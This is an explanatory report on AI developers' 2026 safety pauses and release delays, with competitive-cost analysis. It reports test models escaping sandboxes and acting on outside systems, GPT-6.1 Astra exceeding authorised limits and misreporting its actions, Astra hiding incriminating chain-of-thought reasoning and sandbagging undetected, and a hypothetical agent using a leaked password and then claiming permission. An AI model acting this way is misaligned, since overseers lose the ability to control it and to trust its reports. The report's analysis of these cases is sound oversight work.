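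On 12 June the directive also took Mythos away from the defenders, who had had access since April while Anthropic withheld it from the public. They included US organisations that were in the middle of repairing flaws. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get the model back. The European Union had won an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

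A company that plans a delay can use the time well because it decides what has to happen before the delay ends. In April, Anthropic set itself the condition of building better safeguards, and it tried some of them first on a less capable model. In June, it had to negotiate over a concern that the government's letter did not describe, without knowing how long the talks would take.

Anthropic chose to give up sales in April, so that decision could serve as a costly signal of its intentions. The June suspension followed an order, so it earned the company no trust and gave no evidence of its intentions, except perhaps that it had been slower to withdraw a model than officials wanted.

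An imposed hold could free developers from the prisoner's dilemma, but only if it bound all of them. The directive of 12 June stopped Anthropic but left OpenAI free to sell. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because none had passed the level set by Mythos, but that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. Two weeks later officials applied that approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and for a short time both leading developers were waiting under an arrangement that no law set out. A presidential order of 2 June had only asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release. Anthropic said that it accepted the government's right to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process, set by law, that applied equally to its competitors.

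## The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses of 2026

Seven weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market, OpenAI announced that it had been slowing its work. Between August and November 2026 it paused training twice, released one model late and cancelled another shortly before launch. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the start of its next training run by at least six weeks. In most earlier holds, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, the developer kept a model from the public but continued working on the next one. Several of the 2026 measures paused development itself, which can also delay every later model.

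| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Type of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold | Development pause |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra after adding safety tests | Release delay |
| 20 September to 1 October | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | Development pause |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation |
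| 17 November | Published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra | None |

OpenAI took these steps after models in testing had got out of sealed-off environments and acted on outside systems without permission.

### The August pause and GPT-6 Astra

In addition to the two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." But OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, all training or any customer products.

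OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Some delays will recur, because even a harmless event can interrupt a training run. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It then slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September,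 so the deliberate delay lasted at most 27 days, and ordinary launch preparations probably took up some of that time.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest security capabilities, much as Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for its partners in June.

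### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

GPT-6 Astra had set a higher standard for its successor. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a second comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

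However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Astra was better at controlling that text and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. The fall in flags is therefore harder to interpret, because monitors may flag a model less often if it behaves better or if it reveals less. OpenAI noted that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade.

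OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 twenty-five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra and moved on to GPT-6.2. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) initially described the decision as a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but also less honest about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

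Persistence and overstepping are closely related. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to update its customer records, and the agent finds that it lacks permission to change one file. A persistent agent might ask the file's owner for access, or it might use a password that a colleague left in an old message. Both methods complete the task, so training that rewards completed tasks will encourage both unless the graders can recognise and penalise the second. Dishonesty makes the fault worse. The company can change the password and check the file if the agent reports what it did, but it won't know to do so if the agent claims to have had permission.

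The combination of worse behaviour and weaker monitoring may explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 but not GPT-6.1. In an invented example, Sol oversteps in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and its monitors miss a tenth of those cases, leaving 0.2 undetected oversteps per 1,000 tasks. GPT-6 Astra oversteps half as often, but its monitors miss a fifth of cases, which also leaves 0.2. A successor that oversteps as often as Sol and is as hard to monitor as Astra would double the figure to 0.4. OpenAI calls a model's own good behaviour its main protection and monitoring an additional layer, so a decline in behaviour would be hard to make up for elsewhere.

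GPT-6.2 arrived 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and improvements in areas including professional documents, coding and computer use. These gains in usefulness do not show whether the model is less dishonest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was at least examining one form of dishonesty in the new model.

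OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so its customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned launch day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins its review of the new system card with "We have to stop meeting like this," a reference to how often frontier models were appearing.

### The September halt

The halt that began on 20 September went further than the one in August. It covered training, evaluation and any internal use of tools by OpenAI's newest models, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. ChatGPT and the API that businesses use kept running normally. Instead of restarting the training run that had prompted the halt, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task, so it lost some of the work already done as well as the 11 days.

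The halt also led to lasting changes. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI said that turning these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, was still an aspiration. By November, OpenAI was running all frontier training without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

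### Was there "a real competitive cost"?

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, used that phrase about the September halt in their essay of 30 November, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The halt certainly set OpenAI back in some way, but whether it weakened its competitive position depends on what rivals gained in the meantime.

The cost of the idle chips is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would have cost about $53 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI may have found other work for the chips, or higher, because newer chips cost more to run and the abandoned run had already used computing time.

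Lost research time probably mattered more. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Amodei has said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI was three months ahead or behind, 25 days would be more than a quarter of that gap. But the net loss was smaller, because neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's research and the company used the time to build security systems it would have needed eventually.

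Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that GPT-6 Astra came out. Those updates were ready before the September halt, so they can't have resulted from it, but they gave OpenAI's customers alternatives. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August, when OpenAI announced its first pause.

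The halt left every product on sale, so it could drive away business customers only later, if a model arrived late or turned out weaker than planned. The cancellation of GPT-6.1, by contrast, deprived users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, of an upgrade they might have had in October, when Claude Code was a ready alternative. But an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did could lose business customers as well as win them. Some of the sales OpenAI gave up might have ended in complaints or cancelled contracts.

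Third-quarter revenue can't settle the question either. The quarter ended on 30 September, so it included nearly all of the halt but none of the period when GPT-6.1 would have been on sale. Fourth-quarter revenue will be more informative, but it will also reflect GPT-6.2, competitors' prices and the supply of computing power.

Anthropic did better than OpenAI at fundraising that autumn. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most for any initial public offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). However, Anthropic had filed for the listing in early June, more than two months before OpenAI announced its first pause, and its revenue had already overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI's troubles that autumn may have added a little to the demand for Anthropic's shares, but they did not create it.

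A shortage of computing power probably reduced the cost of waiting. By 11 September, demand for GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, to protect service for existing ones. For every 100,000 people it turned away, OpenAI gave up $20 million a month because it lacked machines, regardless of what it decided about safety. A better model in October would have attracted more people it could not serve. The shortage also weakens the evidence that OpenAI acted on principle, as Siddiqui (2026) implied in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* by treating the sign-up freeze and the talk of a safety pause as a "double-pause".

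This argument has a limit, because a more efficient model can serve more people with the same computers. GPT-6.2 does better work with fewer tokens. If GPT-6.1 would have saved a similar number of tokens, cancelling it prolonged the shortage.

On balance, Altman and Brockman's claim is credible if they meant a few weeks of research time. The evidence for a serious loss of customers, revenue or investment is much weaker.

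### Executives call for a slowdown

OpenAI's pauses coincided with a wider campaign to slow the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. At an OpenAI staff meeting that month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. He then supported "pacing" in public, saying that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call.

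There was no agreed way to carry out a pause. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

On 30 November both companies published more detailed plans. OpenAI's was the proposal for shared capability limits, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. Amodei said governments could slow development either by restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He preferred the second because it would reward companies for building safer technology. A company that solved its safety problems early could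 move on early, whereas a cap on computing would hold back all developers, however careful they were.

### Anthropic's late training run

Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company would use the time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

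News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the model's public release. Ortutay described a delay to pretraining, which fits the announced move from November to January. The two are easy to confuse because the essay also mentioned that Anthropic had separately postponed some recent launches, as its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

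Earlier in the year, according to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, stopped non-essential training and froze the settings of some of its reinforcement-learning environments. The company thereby gave up products and features that the engineers would otherwise have built, though customers might never learn which ones.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in AI development, citing the usual gaps between competitors. If two US companies are three months apart, six weeks is almost half of the gap. US companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so at a steady pace, a six-week delay now represents as much progress as a twelve-week delay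 did then.

Progress will continue during the delay, although those comparisons assume it stops. Anthropic can keep fine-tuning its existing models, selling them and using them to write software. It can also spend the six weeks improving the data and code for the postponed run, so that the resulting model is better. The run might also have started late even without the pause, because outsiders don't know whether the chips, data and software would all have been ready in November.

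### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. A model that writes training code or grades other models' answers could introduce errors or its own undesirable behavior into its successor, and the wait gives staff and outside evaluators time to find such problems first. The outside evaluators can look for them during the two weeks because Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to its employees'.

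Researchers can still use the old model during the wait, so the amount of work lost depends on how much better the new one is. A 14-day wait loses the equivalent of 1.4 days of work if the new model would make research 10% faster, and a full 14 days if it would double the speed. The rule therefore loses little work for small upgrades and the most for large ones, which are also the models that most need checking.

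Amodei's proposed legislation would require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a far stronger model to help build the next one. In the example of doubled speed, the company would lose two to three months of work with each such model. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if the law imposed the same wait on its competitors. This is what one would expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests roughly how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors do not.

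### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to close at $106.45. They had begun trading on 19 November, so this was only their seventh trading day. If the delay worried investors, other factors pushing the price up outweighed that worry.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of how investors valued the six-week delay. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so the day's gain came to more than $100 billion. That is over ten times the roughly $8 billion the company took in every six weeks during the third quarter, and even if investors strongly approved of the delay, it is hard to see how it could be worth that much. Newly listed shares often move sharply while buyers work out what a company is worth, and Amodei's essay gave investors other things to consider, including his support for rules that could also slow Anthropic's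 competitors.

As of early December, nobody could know what Anthropic would lose by the delay. The postponed run had not started and might slip again, and the finished model would probably not reach customers until months after the run began. The first useful evidence will be whether competitors release something over the winter that Anthropic can't match.

### The February policy and being in the lead

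The delay looks surprising next to the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. That policy replaced the company's pledge to pause whenever it could not make its models safe enough with a promise to delay only if it was in the lead. By that standard, a company that was behind or level with others would not have to stop.

If a hypothetical company A is three months ahead of its rival B and waits six weeks, the most capable AI in the world arrives six weeks later and A still leads by about six weeks. If A is three months behind B and waits six weeks, B's models arrive when they would have anyway, and A falls four and a half months behind. A's caution therefore slows the whole field when A is ahead, but when A is behind, it mainly gives more influence to B, which may be less careful.

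Such a promise is weak because somebody has to judge who is ahead. Developers keep their best models private for months, and one company may lead in coding while another leads in science. Anthropic can only guess at OpenAI's unreleased models, so it could honestly conclude that it wasn't leading whenever a delay would be inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

Anthropic could reasonably claim to be in the lead in November. It earned more than OpenAI and was developing its models unusually fast. But OpenAI had published GPT-6.2's system card less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, and Amodei's remark about gaps of a few months suggests that any lead was narrow. Amodei's stated reason for waiting was a higher standard of safety, which does not depend on who is ahead.

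The February policy sets out when Anthropic must delay and leaves it free to delay at other times, so the November decision is compatible with the policy but probably not explained by it. In one respect the decision is closer to the pledge that Anthropic dropped, because the company says it will extend the wait if its safety work falls short in January. However, that condition applies to only one training run, while the old pledge covered every model.

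Competitors' behaviour had also changed since February, when Kaplan spoke of rivals "blazing ahead". By November OpenAI had interrupted its training twice and cancelled a model, and its leaders were calling for common limits. A six-week wait was therefore less likely to leave Anthropic as the only developer holding back than it would have been in the spring. Johnson reported that Amodei meant the delay to nudge other companies towards a larger halt and did not intend to let competitors overtake Anthropic.

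### Critics who see self-interest

Many observers doubted that these companies were making a sacrifice. In late September, the Russian business news site BFM.ru asked experts about OpenAI's halt for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026). They doubted that the company was prepared to give its competitors time and thought public relations might have played a part. OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before Altman was due to address its annual developers' conference and Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI. The timing let both men cite a responsible decision, but OpenAI had to decide at about that time anyway because the launch was planned for October.

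The other charge is that large developers want rules that would protect them from competition. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for outside evaluators, secure training systems and a three-month wait, but a start-up with one model and enough money for a year may not survive the same requirements. Anthropic could therefore gain from strict rules even if they cost it more in total than they cost anyone else.

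Amodei said Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market forces to spread them, not only to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. Altman told TIME in August that getting AI safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". Outsiders can't check these stated motives. Altman's argument about public confidence is also partly commercial, since a company that loses the public's trust may lose customers and invite harsher laws.

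A better reply is that the proposals would constrain the companies making them. OpenAI wants its first capability limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. If regulators enforced such a limit strictly, OpenAI could be among the first companies stopped. But according to Constantin, OpenAI has not specified where the limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

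## How quickly rivals close a gap between AI developers

A six-week delay gives a rival that is two weeks behind time to release first, but not one that is a year behind. Researchers estimate these gaps by comparing models' test scores and release dates. In August 2026 the two leading US developers were about level, and three others were five or six months behind. Most estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to seven months behind.

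### Gaps between US developers

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table shows how far behind each developer was on 13 August 2026 by this measure, counting from the day another company first released a model with a higher score.

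| Developer | Best model | Score | First higher score | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | June 2026 | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | March 2026 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | February 2026 | 6 months |

The "2 months" figure overstates the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Their best scores differ by less than a point, and each has a margin of error of about three points either way. The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra and other later models.

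Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and ten of them were OpenAI's. Google took the record in March 2025 and again that November, but OpenAI took it back after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. Training a frontier model takes longer than 16 days, so OpenAI must have had its next models almost ready. A developer that holds a model back for a few weeks can miss its chance to lead the index if a rival is that close to a release, though it might not have led for long anyway.

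This method misses models that nobody outside the company can test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Anthropic's best score was almost three months behind OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's Fable 5 took the record. Selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since April, so Anthropic had not made three months of progress in those twelve days. Likewise, GPT-4's lead would not have shown up on any such index during the seven months before its release. A developer that holds back its best model therefore looks further behind than it is, which distorts the evidence people need to judge such delays.

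*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The remark fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than it fits Google, xAI or Meta.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the frontier. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of estimates made from resampled test results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

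Even an estimate of six months may be too low. Epoch AI noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. It also noted that developers of closed models don't always release their most capable ones.

Hacking tests show similar or slightly longer gaps. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long ones, a gap of four to seven months. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

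This gap is roughly how long defenders have to repair software before anyone can download a model as good as the one a developer is restricting. Even a model some months behind is dangerous. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so the gap between the US and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was near the low end in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a level the US frontier had passed a little over four months earlier. By mid-August, no model from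 Google, xAI or Meta had scored higher. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3 on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis.

Months are a more useful measure than percentages of how far a rival is behind. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the top US and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. If leading scores rise by 2.7% a month, that gap equals one month of progress, but at 0.3% a month it equals nine.

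### What a development pause costs

The time horizon is a common measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so we can calculate how much progress would be lost during a pause.

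If the measure doubles every *D* months and a company stops development for *d* months, a rival that was level with it and kept working will be ahead by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*) when the pause ends. Six weeks is about 1.4 months. The last column of the table assumes that both companies had a time horizon of 10 hours when the pause began.

| Doubling time (*D*) | Rival's lead after six weeks | Rival's time horizon |
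|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.15 times | 11.5 hours |
| 4 months | 1.27 times | 12.7 hours |
| 2 months | 1.62 times | 16.2 hours |

The evidence best supports a doubling time of four to five months. In January, METR (2026) estimated 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, for the whole period it had studied, but only 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, found 4.8 months. With METR's 130.8-day estimate, a six-week pause puts the rival ahead by a factor of 1.25.

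More recent doubling times are hard to establish because the tests are too easy for the best models. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its researchers still had this problem in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The formula works only for measures that grow exponentially. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year, so a six-week pause amounts to 1.6 points of progress. That is about half the margin of error on a leading model's score. A 1.6-point gap and a 20% shorter time horizon both represent a six-week lag, although the second sounds much worse.

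A release delay doesn't necessarily put a company behind, because the company can keep training models in the meantime. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for 63 days in 2026. If it had stopped development for that long, a rival that had been level would have moved ahead by a factor of 1.4, according to the formula. Instead, Anthropic set a record on Epoch AI's index on the day the hold ended.

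Even a development pause can set a developer back by more than the number of weeks it lasts. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that Anthropic was delaying a training run and also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers would not be improving the next model's abilities once the run began.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

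A pause of a given length also gives up more progress when a company is moving faster. After eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, including about 15 interviews and a study of internal data, METR estimated that the company had roughly doubled its pace compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. On that range, a six-week pause now gives up as much progress as a pause of 8 to 18 weeks would have in the earlier period.

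Much of the estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on that version grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes rivals could close a gap faster if they knew more about its methods.

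The public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic did not beat Fable 5's score in the next two months, and extending the later period to mid-August lowers the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic sped up, though perhaps by less than a factor of two.

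A pause hurts Anthropic's competitive position more if its rivals have also sped up. Say Anthropic makes two units of progress a week, is 20 units ahead of a rival and pauses for six weeks. A rival that also makes two units a week cuts the lead to 8, and Anthropic can't regain the lost 12 units unless it speeds up further. A rival that makes one unit a week cuts the lead only to 14, and Anthropic regains the lost 6 units within six weeks of restarting.

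Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It therefore matters whether staff can still use their best models during a pause. Anthropic's researchers can do so while they wait to start the next training run. OpenAI's August restrictions on models that run code probably slowed a wider range of work.

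### Do customers switch?

A developer can lose share in a growing market without losing any customers. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic had about a sixth of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2024, so at those rates it would have caught up in roughly 20 months even if OpenAI had kept every customer. It actually passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

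Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Yet in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. A developer that releases a model late may therefore lose new projects more often than existing ones.

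Many companies also buy from several developers at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Such a company can move one task to a better model without cancelling anything. Software developers who use OpenRouter can switch even more easily, and Meta's share of open-model use there fell from over a third to zero in seven months. When customers can switch this easily, a developer that briefly delays a model loses more business at first but can also win it back more easily.

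Consumers seem slower than software developers to switch AI models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped a public ranking in November 2025, but ChatGPT probably still had far more users the following spring. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may not notice that another one is slightly better. Anthropic's delay in 2022 let consumers get into the habit of using OpenAI's chatbot, so it was riskier than an equally long delay would be in a market of mostly software developers.

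### First movers in other industries

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three ways a company can gain from entering a market early: getting ahead technologically, securing scarce resources before others do, and winning customers who would find it costly to switch. In AI, the technological advantage fades within months. Scarce resources may matter more, since a company that attracts investment early can reserve chips and data centres that its rivals then can't have.

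Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) that almost half of the pioneers in the 50 product categories they studied had failed. They used historical records because earlier research had often left out companies that no longer existed. The companies that led each market early in its growth did much better, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

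The comparison is loose, because AI companies compete over months and most of those categories were consumer goods, but it suggests that being first to sell a product matters less than leading when the market starts to grow quickly. For chatbots, that was the winter of 2022 to 2023. Holding back a model during such a period could do its developer lasting damage, while the same delay in a settled market might cost only a few weeks of sales.

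### Delays for other reasons

Developers often fall behind without holding anything back for safety. Google set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 but was five months behind by August 2026. For almost six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, no new Google model on the index scored higher. This fits Fortune's August report of stalled models and missed deadlines at Google DeepMind. Google fell further behind in those nine months than Anthropic would in a six-week pause.

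Meta's troubles lasted longer. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In early April 2026, Meta's best model on the index was still Llama 4 Maverick, whose score the frontier had passed almost 19 months earlier. Then Meta released Muse Spark, which cut the gap to less than five months. Like Anthropic's jump in June, this happened because the company had kept developing models that outsiders couldn't see.

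Elon Musk's xAI has missed targets too. Musk moved the expected launch of Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to early 2026, but in mid-August the newest xAI model on Epoch AI's list was Grok 4.6. By then xAI was about six months behind the frontier, up from about three months in February.

The reason for a delay affects its cost mainly through what the company has ready to sell. If a finished model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, holding it back for two months costs $400 million in sales. If the model is no better than the one already on sale, two more months of work on it cost almost nothing in sales, and releasing it early might put customers off. The cost of a delay caused by a shortage of computers is somewhere in between, because the model may be excellent but the company can't serve many more customers with it.

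Safety delays tend to cost more in lost sales than delays caused by weak performance, since a developer's most capable models are usually the most worrying. But safety delays often leave the company in a stronger technical position, with a good model its staff can use in the meantime. GPT-6.1 Astra was a mixed case, because the dishonesty that made it unsafe would also have made it a worse product.

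Customers and investors may also respond to the reason a developer gives for a delay. Admitting that the model is weak gives them cause to look elsewhere, but citing safety may gain the developer some trust and can imply that the model is powerful. Developers therefore have an incentive to say that an ordinary delay is for safety, and outsiders can seldom test the claim until the model comes out.
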